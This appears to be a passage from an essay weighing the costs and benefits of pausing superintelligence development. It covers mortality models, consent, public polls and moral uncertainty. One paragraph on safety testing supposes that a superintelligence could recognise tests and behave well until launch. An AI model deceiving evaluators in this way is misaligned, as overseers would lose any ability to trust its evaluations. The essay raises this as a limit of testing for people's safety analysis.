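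By contrast, a breakthrough against ageing would lengthen the best pause. Suppose annual mortality fell to 1 in 1,400 before anyone launched superintelligence. For a 50% risk, the best pause would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 at a 3% discount rate, and to nearly 15 at a 1.5% rate. The real death rate lies between 1 in 1,400 and the original scenario's 2.5%, so at a 3% discount rate the best pause for that risk should be between 1.3 and 6.3 years.

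People could change their plans before the treatment arrives. If they became confident that the rate of decline with age would fall by 90% within five years, most could expect to be alive in 50 years. Bostrom calculates that a 50-year wait would then harm them less than a ten-year wait would now. When a reader suggested freezing the dead for later revival, he replied that progress in that field or in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the optimal wait. Another reason he gives for pausing late instead of early is that AI short of superintelligence might speed up such medicine.

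### Letting tests decide

All these models assume people know the launch risk, but in practice they would have to find out. In Bostrom's testing model, the risk when AGI first becomes available is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work cuts the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing the catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing the test.

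The average of the seven values is 50%. If researchers could run one such test at the start, a pass would lower their estimate to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%. Because a single result could change the estimate that much, the best plan is a rule for whether to launch or keep working given each set of results, rather than a launch date fixed in advance.

In the scenario where AGI is available now, such a rule leads to an average wait of 1.4 years if the initial risk was really 1% and 8.9 years if it was really 99%. Testing can lengthen or shorten the average wait. With 5% yearly progress after the burst, it raises the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. With 10% progress, the wait falls from 6.3 years to 4.2, while the risk rises slightly, because people no longer spend years improving systems that were already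 fairly safe.

The model's tests are crude, since a system with a 10% risk passes nearly as often as one with a 20% risk, but the model assumes that systems don't try to deceive them. A superintelligence that recognised a test could behave well until its launch, so a pass would be weak evidence of safety. If the most dangerous systems were also the best at passing, a run of passes could even be a reason for suspicion. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on bad results.

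### Pausing for safety when AI brings growth

In *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), Houlden extends Jones's model, which weighs faster economic growth against a yearly risk of extinction. Jones assumed that the economy stops growing when people switch the AI off. If the economy instead keeps growing by 2% a year, there is less reason to run the AI. With 10% growth under AI, a 1% yearly extinction risk and a γ of 1.01, the optimal length of time to run it falls from 37 years to 15. By Jones's formula, the total risk people accept falls from about 31% to 14%.

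Houlden then considers a pause before people start. Suppose AI would bring 30% growth a year, and a six-month pause for safety work would cut its yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases, the pause does slightly more harm than good because people have to wait for the extra wealth. The pause helps when additional wealth remains valuable even to the rich (a low γ), provided that the discount rate is also low or the pause cuts risk by the larger amount. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future, and the losses are around 0.4%.

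In Houlden's original results, when people can choose how long to pause, the best choice in most cases is not to pause. According to a correction in August 2025, the code had searched for a local optimum instead of a global one, and the repaired code finds worthwhile pauses in cases that the original table got wrong. This kind of error is easy to make because a six-month wait may do more harm than good even when a ten-year wait would be worthwhile, so a program that tries only small changes can stop at zero. For the same reason, the results for a six-month pause are weak evidence about longer ones.

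In Houlden's model, a successful launch brings no medical benefits, so a pause delays wealth but not cures. Houlden also assumes that risk falls on its own during a pause, but points out that a real pause would need to come with spending on safety research.

### What would five years achieve?

The case for a pause depends largely on how much safer a launch would be afterwards. About 3.8% of people alive today would die during a five-year pause at the current death rate. If the launch risk is 20%, the pause would have to reduce it by just over three percentage points to save lives on balance. At the 2.5% annual death rate, the reduction would have to be nearly 11 points. The table compares several assumptions about safety work.

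| Assumption about five years of safety work | Launch risk afterwards, starting from 20% | Worth it at the current death rate? | Worth it at 2.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the remaining risk removed each year | 18.1% | No | No |
| 5% removed each year | 15.5% | Yes | No |
| One percentage point removed each year (McAleese) | 15% | Yes | No |
| 10% removed each year | 11.8% | Yes | No |
| A burst once AGI exists, then 5% a year (Bostrom) | 8.6% | Yes | Yes |

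People who expect little from a pause think researchers cannot do much to improve safety without the system that will eventually be launched. Researchers may spend five years making weaker models safe and then find that the final design works differently. If the pause stops all work on capabilities, they also lose the chance to study more advanced models and use them as assistants. A badly designed pause can also backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful developers.

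Supporters of a pause reply that the time is useful for more than technical research. One critic of Bostrom argues that, without advanced AI, people would soon develop much safer technologies that helped humanity govern itself better. Another commenter agrees that a pause is feasible but thinks a general improvement in how civilisation is run is much less realistic. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested using genetic engineering to create exceptionally intelligent people who could help with the problem. Five years would be far too short for that, because the children would still be too young to help.

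Both sides could be right about different pauses. In Bostrom's burst scenario, waiting five years removes more than 11 percentage points of risk, but more than nine of those points come in the first 1.3 years. The remaining 3.7 years remove less than two points and lose more lives than they save. A five-year pause before AGI exists has no such burst, but it is still worthwhile if ordinary research removes 5% of the risk each year, a rate nobody has measured. Someone who thinks research is equally likely to remove 10% of the risk each year or none should expect five years to remove about four points, which is still enough to justify the pause.

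The starting risk matters as much as the speed of safety research. If the risk is 2%, even reducing it by 10% a year removes less than one percentage point in five years, and far more people die because of the pause than are saved by it. If the risk is 95%, reducing it by 1% a year lowers it to about 90% in five years, which nearly doubles the chance of survival, from 5% to almost 10%. The most pessimistic people therefore have good reason to wait even if they think safety research is making almost no progress.

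## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf?

Bostrom's surgery analogy fails on consent. A patient who agrees to a dangerous heart operation is risking their own life, but a company that launches a superintelligence, or a government that lets it, would be risking the lives of 8.3 billion people, and nobody has asked most of them. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however much the operation would help.

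Bostrom told critics that the patient in his analogy presumably makes the final decision, and that people can study the costs and benefits of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but anyone who wants to act on it needs a separate argument about who has the authority to decide.

Doctors sometimes operate without consent. If an unconscious patient will die without surgery, the surgeon can assume that the patient would agree. A developer who claims that people would likewise agree to a launch if they understood the odds has a weaker case, because people can be asked, and the average person would have a 0.76% chance of dying during a year spent asking.

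### Häggström's case for consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, including two of the passenger's relatives. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He sees three differences: nobody knows the odds for AI, the stakes are far larger, and the driver at least asked the passenger. He thinks all three give Altman more reason to hold back.

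The point about stakes is the weakest, because the possible benefits are larger too. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% risk of death reduces expected life by about five months. It would be absurd to accept that loss for five minutes, but it would be a small loss in exchange for 1,400 years. So the taxi comparison works well for a release that brings a somewhat better product, but poorly for a launch that would probably stop ageing.

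Häggström admits that the medical idea of informed consent is hard to apply to projects that affect everyone. Giving each person a veto would stop almost any large project, but without vetoes some people bear a risk they didn't agree to, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to calling that informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He adds that even a successful AI launch would transform work and most of society, so people should have a say whether or not they fear extinction.

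In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a blanket ban, which "might" be too much. He thinks the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

A majority vote justifies a risk differently than a patient's signature does. If 60% of people voted to launch, the other 3.3 billion would face a risk they had not accepted. The justification to them would be that the procedure was fair, as it is for citizens who lose a vote on going to war. That justification is stronger because the majority would run the same risk as the minority. But about three in ten people are under 18, many adults live in countries without free elections, and no existing institution could hold a world vote.

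Societies let people impose small risks on others without asking, as drivers do on pedestrians. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 as roughly the most that a hazardous industry may impose on any member of the public. A 5% launch risk is 500 times as large. The lecture slides *What determines the price of precaution?* set out a more general rule, proposed by the philosopher Christian Munthe, that society has reason to stop an activity that may do great harm unless someone has shown that its risks are not too serious. This puts the burden of proof on developers, as Häggström also wants, but does not forbid every risk of extinction.

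### Nobody agreed to wait, either

People who die while a technology is delayed did not consent to the delay. If a launch needs the agreement of a majority, a supporter of speed can ask why a ban does not need it too. Requiring a vote only for the launch favours the status quo, which is the kind of preference Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is meant to expose.

One answer is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. A man dying of kidney failure has a strong claim to help, but he cannot demand a treatment with a 5% chance of killing everyone else in the hospital. However, a government that shuts down a laboratory does more than decline to help him, because it stops someone who might have saved him. People may usually stop a rescuer who seriously endangers bystanders, but not one who puts them at a one-in-a-billion risk, so the argument from consent still depends on how large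 the launch risk is.

Another answer is that people can reverse a decision to wait, but not a launch that kills everyone. This is a good reason to require more agreement for a launch than for a short delay, but it weakens as delays accumulate, because the deaths of people who die waiting are also irreversible.

### Who gains from speed?

Bostrom accepts that the best launch date differs from person to person. If a successful launch would stop ageing, waiting another year makes someone safer when that year's work lowers the launch risk by more than roughly their own chance of dying that year. The required reduction is about ten percentage points for someone in their mid-eighties, 0.4 points for a healthy 50-year-old, and perhaps 0.2 points for a typical person of about 31, close to the world's median age.

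A majority vote could therefore favor a different choice from the one that minimizes expected deaths. If a year's work lowers a 20% risk by half a percentage point, waiting that year leads to more expected deaths than it prevents, because the risk would have to fall by about 0.6 points for waiting to save lives overall. Yet most people would be safer waiting, since the deaths during the year fall mainly on a minority who are old or ill.

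Bostrom also thinks that people whose lives are going badly can rationally accept more risk, because they have less to lose and more to gain. He argues that people in poor countries, though younger on average and so seemingly with more reason to wait, still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even if their youth narrows the gap.

This assumes that the poor would get the cures as soon as the rich. If a treatment took 15 years to reach a village, a villager with a 3% chance of dying each year would have a 37% chance of dying before it arrived, but would have faced the full launch risk on the first day. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that the people who carry out a successful launch might gain exceptional profits and glory. He leaves these inequalities out of his analysis, but they are a reason not to let developers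 decide alone.

### Priority for the worst off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch than adding up everyone's gains would, because the poor have less to lose and the old and sick cannot wait for a safer launch. But age complicates the argument, because there are several ways to decide whether an old person is worse off than a young one.

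| What makes someone better off | Who then gets priority | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years still to come | The old | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later |
| A longer life in total | In rich countries, people of around 80 most of all; unclear in poor ones | Earlier in rich countries |
| Reaching about 70 | The young, who may not get there | Much later |

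Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived should count against someone. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it. Comparing people by total lifespan explains this well, since both would otherwise die at the same age. By that measure, people around 80 in rich countries are the least fortunate, because the young can expect decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most people will.

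The strongest support for waiting comes from the idea that a life of about 70 years is complete. On this view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before 70 is bad, but living much longer adds little. A 33-year-old who would otherwise die at 73 would then gain nothing from a longer life, and would accept no launch risk for its sake. If the launch also made life twice as good, they would accept a risk of up to 50%, still far below 97%. The old would have little to lose from a failed launch, so the young would take priority.

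He suspects the view confuses age with what usually comes with it, such as pain, loneliness and failing health. Superintelligence is supposed to remove those problems. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The relatives and others who answered for them underestimated how much the patients wanted that time. Patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

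The study is good evidence that years after 80 are valuable to the people who live them, but it does not show that an 80-year-old has as strong a claim to extra years as a child. Someone could think both lives are worth extending and still save the child first.

The case for speed has another problem. Bostrom decides who is worst off by asking how people would fare without superintelligence. But a failed launch would kill about two billion children under 15, and anyone who judges lives by their total length would have to count those children among the worst off. A prioritarian who gives extra weight to the people who end up worst off, rather than to those who would be worst off without superintelligence, might well prefer to wait.

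### What people say they would accept

Polls suggest that most Americans want to go slowly. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of 2,000 adults surveyed said superhuman AI should wait until developers can prove it safe. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. An amateur pollster's report, *my hobby running deranged surveys*, covers both longer lives and AI, with about 200 to 500 Americans answering each question. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults about an AI pause.

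| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Should superhuman AI wait until it is proven safe? | 64% yes |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Support for fast, unregulated development | 5% |
| *my hobby running deranged surveys* | Would you live forever in perfect health and youth, if you could change your mind at any time? | 66% yes, 14% no |
| *my hobby running deranged surveys* | Should greatly extending healthy, youthful life be a top priority for humanity? | 35% yes, 35% no |
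| *my hobby running deranged surveys* | Is building superintelligent AI a good idea? | 6% good, 75% bad |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Support for a pause on some AI research | 51% |

Advocates sometimes claim more than these answers show. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure includes everyone who was undecided. The institute's fuller analysis, Future of Life Institute (2025), finds that nearly three-quarters support slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds support an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. More than a third must have supported both. Those positions are compatible if the pause comes first, but the answers don't show what people would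 want if AI were never proven safe.

The wording of a poll question can change the answers a good deal. Rethink Priorities used more neutral wording than YouGov, whose polls had found 58–61% support for a pause. Yet when YouGov changed the order of its questions and asked 1,000 new people, about as many as before were worried about AI ending humanity. Answers about longer lives are less stable. In 2013, 56% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they would not want treatments that let them live to 120 or more, perhaps because they pictured decades of frailty.

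People may also be judging something they do not believe is possible. When the amateur pollster described superhuman AI to respondents in mid-2025, only 25% thought it would ever be possible. About half a year later, 35% did. People can consistently want eternal youth and oppose superintelligence if they doubt that superintelligence would provide it, or think the technology too dangerous. Bostrom adds that people's stated preferences can differ from their own interests because they misjudge the facts, care about others, or say what seems respectable.

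None of these polls asked what chance of extinction people would accept in return for much longer lives. Häggström predicts that the average person would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. One of his readers replied that they would certainly accept 1% and might consider 20%, and Häggström conceded that his evidence was anecdotal. People do accept smaller risks for much smaller benefits. In England and Wales in 2011, about two in every thousand patients died within 45 days of a knee replacement. Refusing 900 extra healthy years because of a 1% risk would be odd by comparison, unless people distrust the offer or think everyone dying at once is far worse than their own death.

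The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%, partly because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

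Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people, and opinion elsewhere may be quite different. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The American polls are good evidence against the claim that the public has tacitly agreed to a race, but they cannot show what most people worldwide would choose after hearing about both the deaths from waiting and the danger of launching.

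### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

A small group has faced a decision like this before. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, suggested that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. This would release more heat, which might set off more fusion until the whole atmosphere burned. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely.

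The best-known analysis is a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. A nuclear fire can spread only if fusion adds energy to the hot air faster than radiation removes it. They found that radiation removes energy faster at every temperature, even on pessimistic assumptions, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the narrowest point. Häggström quotes their last sentence, in which they call further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. He compares the report with OpenAI's on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, and released it despite also calling for more research.

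His account of the bomb gets the dates wrong. The first test took place in July 1945, and the report is dated August 1946. The physicists had done earlier calculations, but nobody could have read that closing sentence before going ahead with the test.

Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, is often credited with setting a limit: he would stop the work if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million. The figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, 17 years after the event, after interviewing him. No known wartime document contains it. The 1946 report compares energy gains with losses and gives no probability, so it is hard to see how anyone could have calculated that the risk was just under the limit, as Buck's article claims. Bethe later insisted that ignition was impossible and that there had never been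 a probability to discuss. In his 1956 memoir, Compton gave no number but wrote that the bombs must never be made without a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea.

Three in a million is a strict limit, whoever came up with it. With today's population, it would mean about 25,000 expected deaths, as many as occur worldwide in three and a half hours. Aaronson's 2% is nearly 7,000 times higher. He is weighing that risk against much larger benefits, but the physicists also thought the stakes were high. They had feared that Germany would build the bomb first, though Germany surrendered before the test.

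Because the Manhattan Project was secret, the public had no say in whether to risk igniting the atmosphere, and most of the world's physicists could not check the calculation that this would not happen. That calculation was right, but a later one for a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll was wrong. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the test to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because they had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb, would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose crew had not agreed to the test either.

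## How can a decision-maker give weight to both views at once?

Many people find both the person-affecting view and the impersonal view plausible, but the two can support opposite conclusions about a delay. Suppose that launching superintelligence a year later would result in up to 62 million deaths among people alive today and cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With 8.3 billion people alive, the cut saves about 8 million of them in expectation, so the delay causes up to 54 million more deaths than it prevents. The risk would have to fall by about 0.75 points for the delay to break even for present people. If 10^16 possible future lives count too, the 0.1-point cut saves 10^13 (ten trillion) lives in expectation, and the delay is clearly worthwhile.

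The conflict between the two views depends mostly on the estimate of 10^16 future people. Someone who accepts the objections to longtermism and expects only 30 billion more people would reject the delay on both views. Anyone who accepts the larger number has two sound calculations with opposite results and needs a way to combine them.

### Weighting each view by how likely it is

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that people should treat doubts about morality like doubts about facts. They imagine someone who is sure it is wrong to eat an animal that counts as a person, but unsure whether chickens do. She may not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt required different treatment, she would have to find out which one she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which would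 be strange.

When the facts are in doubt, the standard rule is to maximise expected value. The equivalent for moral doubt is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given moral theory. The decision-maker multiplies this by their credence in the theory, which is the probability they give to its being true, and adds up the results for every theory they take seriously. If c is the credence in the impersonal view, the delay is better when

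c × 10^13 > (1 − c) × 54 million

At a credence of 1%, the left side is 100 billion lives and the right side is 53 million, so someone who is 99% sure that only existing people matter should act almost as if they were sure of the opposite. A credence of one in 185,000 would be enough to make the left side larger.

Doubts about the facts hardly help. Suppose the same person has almost no idea whether a delay makes a launch safer, and sees a 50.1% chance that it cuts the risk by 0.1 points and a 49.9% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected cut is only 0.0002 points, but at 1% credence it still counts for 200 million lives, over three times as many as the delay would lose. If the two chances were swapped, the case for launching at once would be just as strong. The decision would depend on a difference of a fifth of a percentage point between the two chances, and nobody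 can estimate them that precisely.

### The charge of fanaticism

Critics call this kind of result fanaticism. In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that any sure good, however large, is worse than a tiny chance of some much greater good. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Someone who thinks this theory is very unlikely to be true might still have to arrange their whole life around not killing insects.

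Infinite stakes cause a worse problem. If a theory treats lying as infinitely wrong, any credence in it rules out a lie that would save ten lives. But a decision-maker should also have some credence in a theory that treats letting those people die as infinitely wrong, and then the sum is undefined. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord acknowledge that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution. They reply that this is no special objection to their method, because the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts, such as a small chance that churchgoers will enter an infinitely good heaven.

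The delay is a mild case compared with the one in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper on fanaticism, which discusses whether to fund a project that is probably physically impossible but would do enormous good if it worked. A 1% credence and a 0.1-point cut in risk are much larger than that project's chance of success, and people routinely take precautions against smaller dangers. The charge of fanaticism is fairer against someone who would delay on a credence of one in 185,000.

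Fanaticism also has serious defenders, who argue that the alternatives are worse. Suppose someone could save a million people for certain. A 99% chance of saving a billion seems better. Reducing that chance by another 1% of its value while multiplying the number saved by another thousand seems better again. After 1,000 such swaps, each apparently an improvement, the chance of saving anyone is about one in 23,000.

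Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value gambles must be reckless, timid, or non-transitive. Someone who follows a reckless theory would give up any sure gain for a tiny chance of something vast. Someone who follows a timid theory would sometimes pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, adds that people who avoid fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on remote events that those choices cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

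The table applies the main ways out to the delay.

| Way out | Effect on the example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore very small probabilities | Probably none, since neither 1% nor 0.1% is very small | A year's delay might count while 365 separate delays of a day did not, because each cuts the risk by only 0.0003 points |
| Put a ceiling on total value | The delay fails, even for someone sure of the impersonal view, if the ceiling is below about 60 billion lives' worth | The value of saving people depends on how many good lives there have already been, in ancient Egypt and elsewhere |
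| Give up transitivity | Someone can accept every swap in the chain and still prefer the sure thing they started with | They may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and so have no best option |
| Give the impersonal view no credence at all | The delay fails | They must be certain about a question that divides philosophers, and no argument could ever change their mind |

Tarsney (2023) also concludes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can satisfy the intuition against fanaticism in every case. But Russell (2021) finds the arguments of Wilkinson and of Beckstead and Thomas unpersuasive in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, because the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism too. Every position may therefore have implications that are hard to accept, which is a reason not to dismiss the 1% result as absurd but a weak basis for accepting 62 million deaths.

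### Changing the scale

The calculation assumed that a present life is worth the same on both views, which is natural but not the only possibility. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss someone who usually gives animals very little weight but has some credence in the view that animals and humans matter equally. That view could mean that animals matter far more than most people think, which would make eating meat a grave risk, or that humans matter far less, which would not.

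Similarly, the impersonal view could add the value of future lives to that of present ones, or it could spread the same total value over many more people. If human extinction is equally bad on both views, the delay saves 0.1% of the value at stake on the impersonal view and loses about 0.65% on the person-affecting view. The credence in the impersonal view needed to justify the delay then rises from one in 185,000 to 87%.

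Some theories may have no common scale. For these, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest treating the theories equally by adjusting each one's scores to have the same variance, a measure of spread. Statisticians similarly compare a child's height and weight by how far each is from the average. The decision-maker then uses the adjusted scores in the usual calculation. With only two options, such as delaying and not delaying, the gap between them becomes the same size for both theories, so the theory with more credence determines the choice.

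It is doubtful that this method applies here. The two views seem to give a present life the same value and to differ only about future lives, which would give them a common scale. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reserve equal say for theories that cannot be compared, and they agree with the philosopher Andrew Sepielli that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. If the impersonal view implies that the stakes are enormous, shrinking them misrepresents it. The impersonal view can also still determine the choice for someone unsure which scale is right. With 1% credence in that view, and only a 1% chance that a present life is worth the same on both views, the combined chance is one in 10,000, which is still enough to justify the delay.

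### Acting on the favourite theory

Another approach is to follow whichever theory the decision-maker finds most credible, which avoids having to put the theories on a common scale. Someone who gives 60% credence to the person-affecting view and 40% to the impersonal view would reject the delay.

The result of this rule depends on how one counts theories. Versions of the person-affecting view disagree about whether children born during the delay count as people who will exist anyway. If the 60% is split equally between two such versions, each gets 30%, and the impersonal view becomes the favourite with 40%. The delay then goes ahead, although both person-affecting versions oppose it and nothing of substance has changed. Choosing the option most likely to be right, instead of the theory most likely to be true, solves this problem, because the two versions' shares together give 60% against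 the delay.

However, both rules ignore how much is at stake. If one theory is 51% likely and the other 49%, a decision-maker following either rule would accept a disaster according to the less likely theory to avoid a trivial loss according to the other. They would also never choose a compromise that no theory ranks first, even if it is nearly the best option on all of them.

### What a bargain could look like

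Launching superintelligence matters to people alive today mainly for the medicine it would bring, while the priority for future people is that the most dangerous step goes well. A decision-maker could therefore compromise by delaying only that launch and putting far more money and effort into other medical research, including AI designed only for biology.

Suppose this package saves 40 million of the 62 million people who would otherwise die because of the delay, which is a generous guess. Suppose it also cuts the risk of extinction by 0.08 points instead of 0.1, because the medical AI carries some danger.

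| Option | Present lives, on balance | Future lives, in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0 | 0 |
| Delay with faster medicine | −15 million | 8 trillion |
| Delay alone | −54 million | 10 trillion |

Neither view ranks the package first, but it achieves 80% of what the delay alone would do for future people, with less than a third of the net loss to present people. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would rarely select it. If a present life is worth the same on both views, the package is best only when credence in the impersonal view is between about one in 520,000 and one in 52,000. Above that range, the extra two trillion future lives from the delay alone outweigh everything else. Newberry and Ord object more generally that the method tends to choose extremes even when a good compromise is available.

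### A parliament of theories

One proposal is to settle such questions by imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The delegates negotiate before they vote. Bostrom came up with the idea and developed it with Toby Ord. When Bostrom (2009) first described it publicly, he offered it as a metaphor that seemed roughly right, not as an exact theory.

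In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates expect a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Even a small party can then affect the outcome, so a large one has reason to offer it something. But after they vote, the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice that no lottery takes place, but these delegates are imaginary and can be assumed not to know.

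Suppose 60 delegates hold the person-affecting view and 40 hold the impersonal view. If they fail to agree, the lottery has a 40% chance of producing the delay alone, for an expected loss of 21 million present lives and an expected gain of four trillion future ones. The package loses only 15 million present lives and gains eight trillion future ones. Both parties do better with the package, so all 100 delegates should vote for it.

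With one impersonal delegate and 99 on the other side, the majority would lose only about half a million lives in expectation from the lottery, so they would choose it over the package. They might still concede something much smaller, such as a delay of a few days. The parliament resists fanaticism because the impersonal party cannot gain power by pointing to the size of the future. But that party can give way on other questions in return for caution about the launch, which matters most to it.

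On these figures, both parties prefer the package to the lottery when credence in the impersonal view is between 29% and 80%. Equalising the variances across all three options selects the package when that credence is between 27% and 79%. The close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that people with substantial credence in both views should favour a compromise, whichever method they use.

Oddly, however, ruling out an option that equal variance did not choose can change its choice. At 60% credence in the impersonal view, it selects the package from the three options, but if launching without a delay is ruled out, it selects the delay alone. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord admit that their method can do this, but think the problems with comparing all conceivable options are more serious.

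The parliament can also be inconsistent. When three theories have equal credence, it may choose A over B, B over C and C over A. If it takes decisions one at a time, it can make a series of choices that every party thinks worse than another available series. Considering all of a person's decisions together would avoid this, but nobody could do the calculation. Newberry and Ord accept inconsistency as a nearly unavoidable consequence of resisting fanaticism, as Beckstead and Thomas's result would suggest.

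The outcome also depends on what happens if talks fail. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) develops the metaphor with the mathematics of bargaining, in which this fallback is central. If the fallback were an immediate launch instead of a lottery, the person-affecting delegates would lose 15 million lives by accepting the package, so they would have no reason to agree. Bargains between real groups have this weakness, since people who want caution may have little to offer a company that can launch without them. Real groups can also break their promises once they have what they want.

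Bostrom told critics that the person-affecting analysis in his 2026 paper might be one part of a more plausible view, or "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'". One critic replied that one faction of his parliament seemed to have staged a coup, because the paper did so little to acknowledge the others. If the analysis represents only one caucus, its launch dates are starting points for negotiation, and a parliament that also gave substantial weight to impersonal views would usually settle on more caution.

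### Dividing the budget

Worldview diversification means dividing resources among several moral outlooks and using each share to do as much good as possible by that outlook's standards. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, adopted this approach to avoid staking its whole budget on one set of assumptions. Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, suspects that many donors do something similar, and that when they give to causes other than existential risk, they are usually making "a sort of moral parliament maneuver" rather than calculating that the other cause is better.

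Money is easy to divide between the two views. Someone with a billion dollars and credences of 60% and 40% could spend $600 million on health programmes, saving about 130,000 people at $4,500 each, and $400 million on making AI safer. Neither cause gets the full budget, but neither kind of spending increases deaths from disease or the risk of extinction.

A launch is harder to divide because everyone gets the same date. The nearest equivalent is to delay it for 40% of the year, or about five months. If the lives lost and gained are proportional to the length of the delay, this loses 21 million present lives and gains four trillion future ones. Those are exactly the numbers the lottery offered, so the package is better than this delay on both views. A decision-maker who gives weight to two views can therefore do better by making trades between them than by choosing a point in the middle.

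Alexander thinks that people who care about the next century and people who care about the far future rarely disagree in practice, since an AI catastrophe would be terrible for both. In a comment on his post, MacAskill warned that the agreement might not last. People who care only about the present might notice how much they could gain from AI, judge the danger small by comparison, and push for faster development. Whether to delay AI is one decision on which the two groups could disagree for this reason.

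The table shows what each method recommends for three levels of credence in the impersonal view, with the package available.

| Method | 1% | 40% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, with present lives worth the same on both views | Delay alone | Delay alone | Delay alone |
| Equal variance | No delay | Package | Delay alone |
| Favourite theory | No delay | No delay | Delay alone |
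| Parliament | No delay, or a very short one | Package | Delay alone, perhaps with some help for medicine |
| Splitting the year by credence | 4 days | 5 months | 11 months |

Only the first method lets a 1% credence determine the choice. But the others avoid this by limiting how much the size of the stakes can count, and someone convinced that 10^16 lives are at risk will see that as ignoring the most important fact about the decision.

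### What the benefit heuristic adds

The benefit heuristic is most useful as a check on a calculation that someone has reason to distrust. It is not another moral theory, because it gives present and future lives no value that the two views leave out. In the example, the 62 million deaths come from mortality statistics and an assumption about medicine, while the ten trillion lives come from multiplying a guess about safety work by a guess about the next billion years. If the safety work would raise the risk instead of lowering it, the delay loses lives on both views.

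Under this heuristic, a decision-maker needs a reason to believe in the 0.1-point advantage before accepting the deaths a delay would cause. A bare 50.1% chance that the delay helps would not be enough, however many future lives there might be, but a tested safety method that needs another year might be. This policy is timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, because it can pass up an enormous expected gain. It is easier to defend when the evidence is very weak than as a rule for all very small probabilities. People can know that a lottery ticket has one chance in ten million, whereas a 50.1% guess about the effects of a delay could easily be 49.9% tomorrow.

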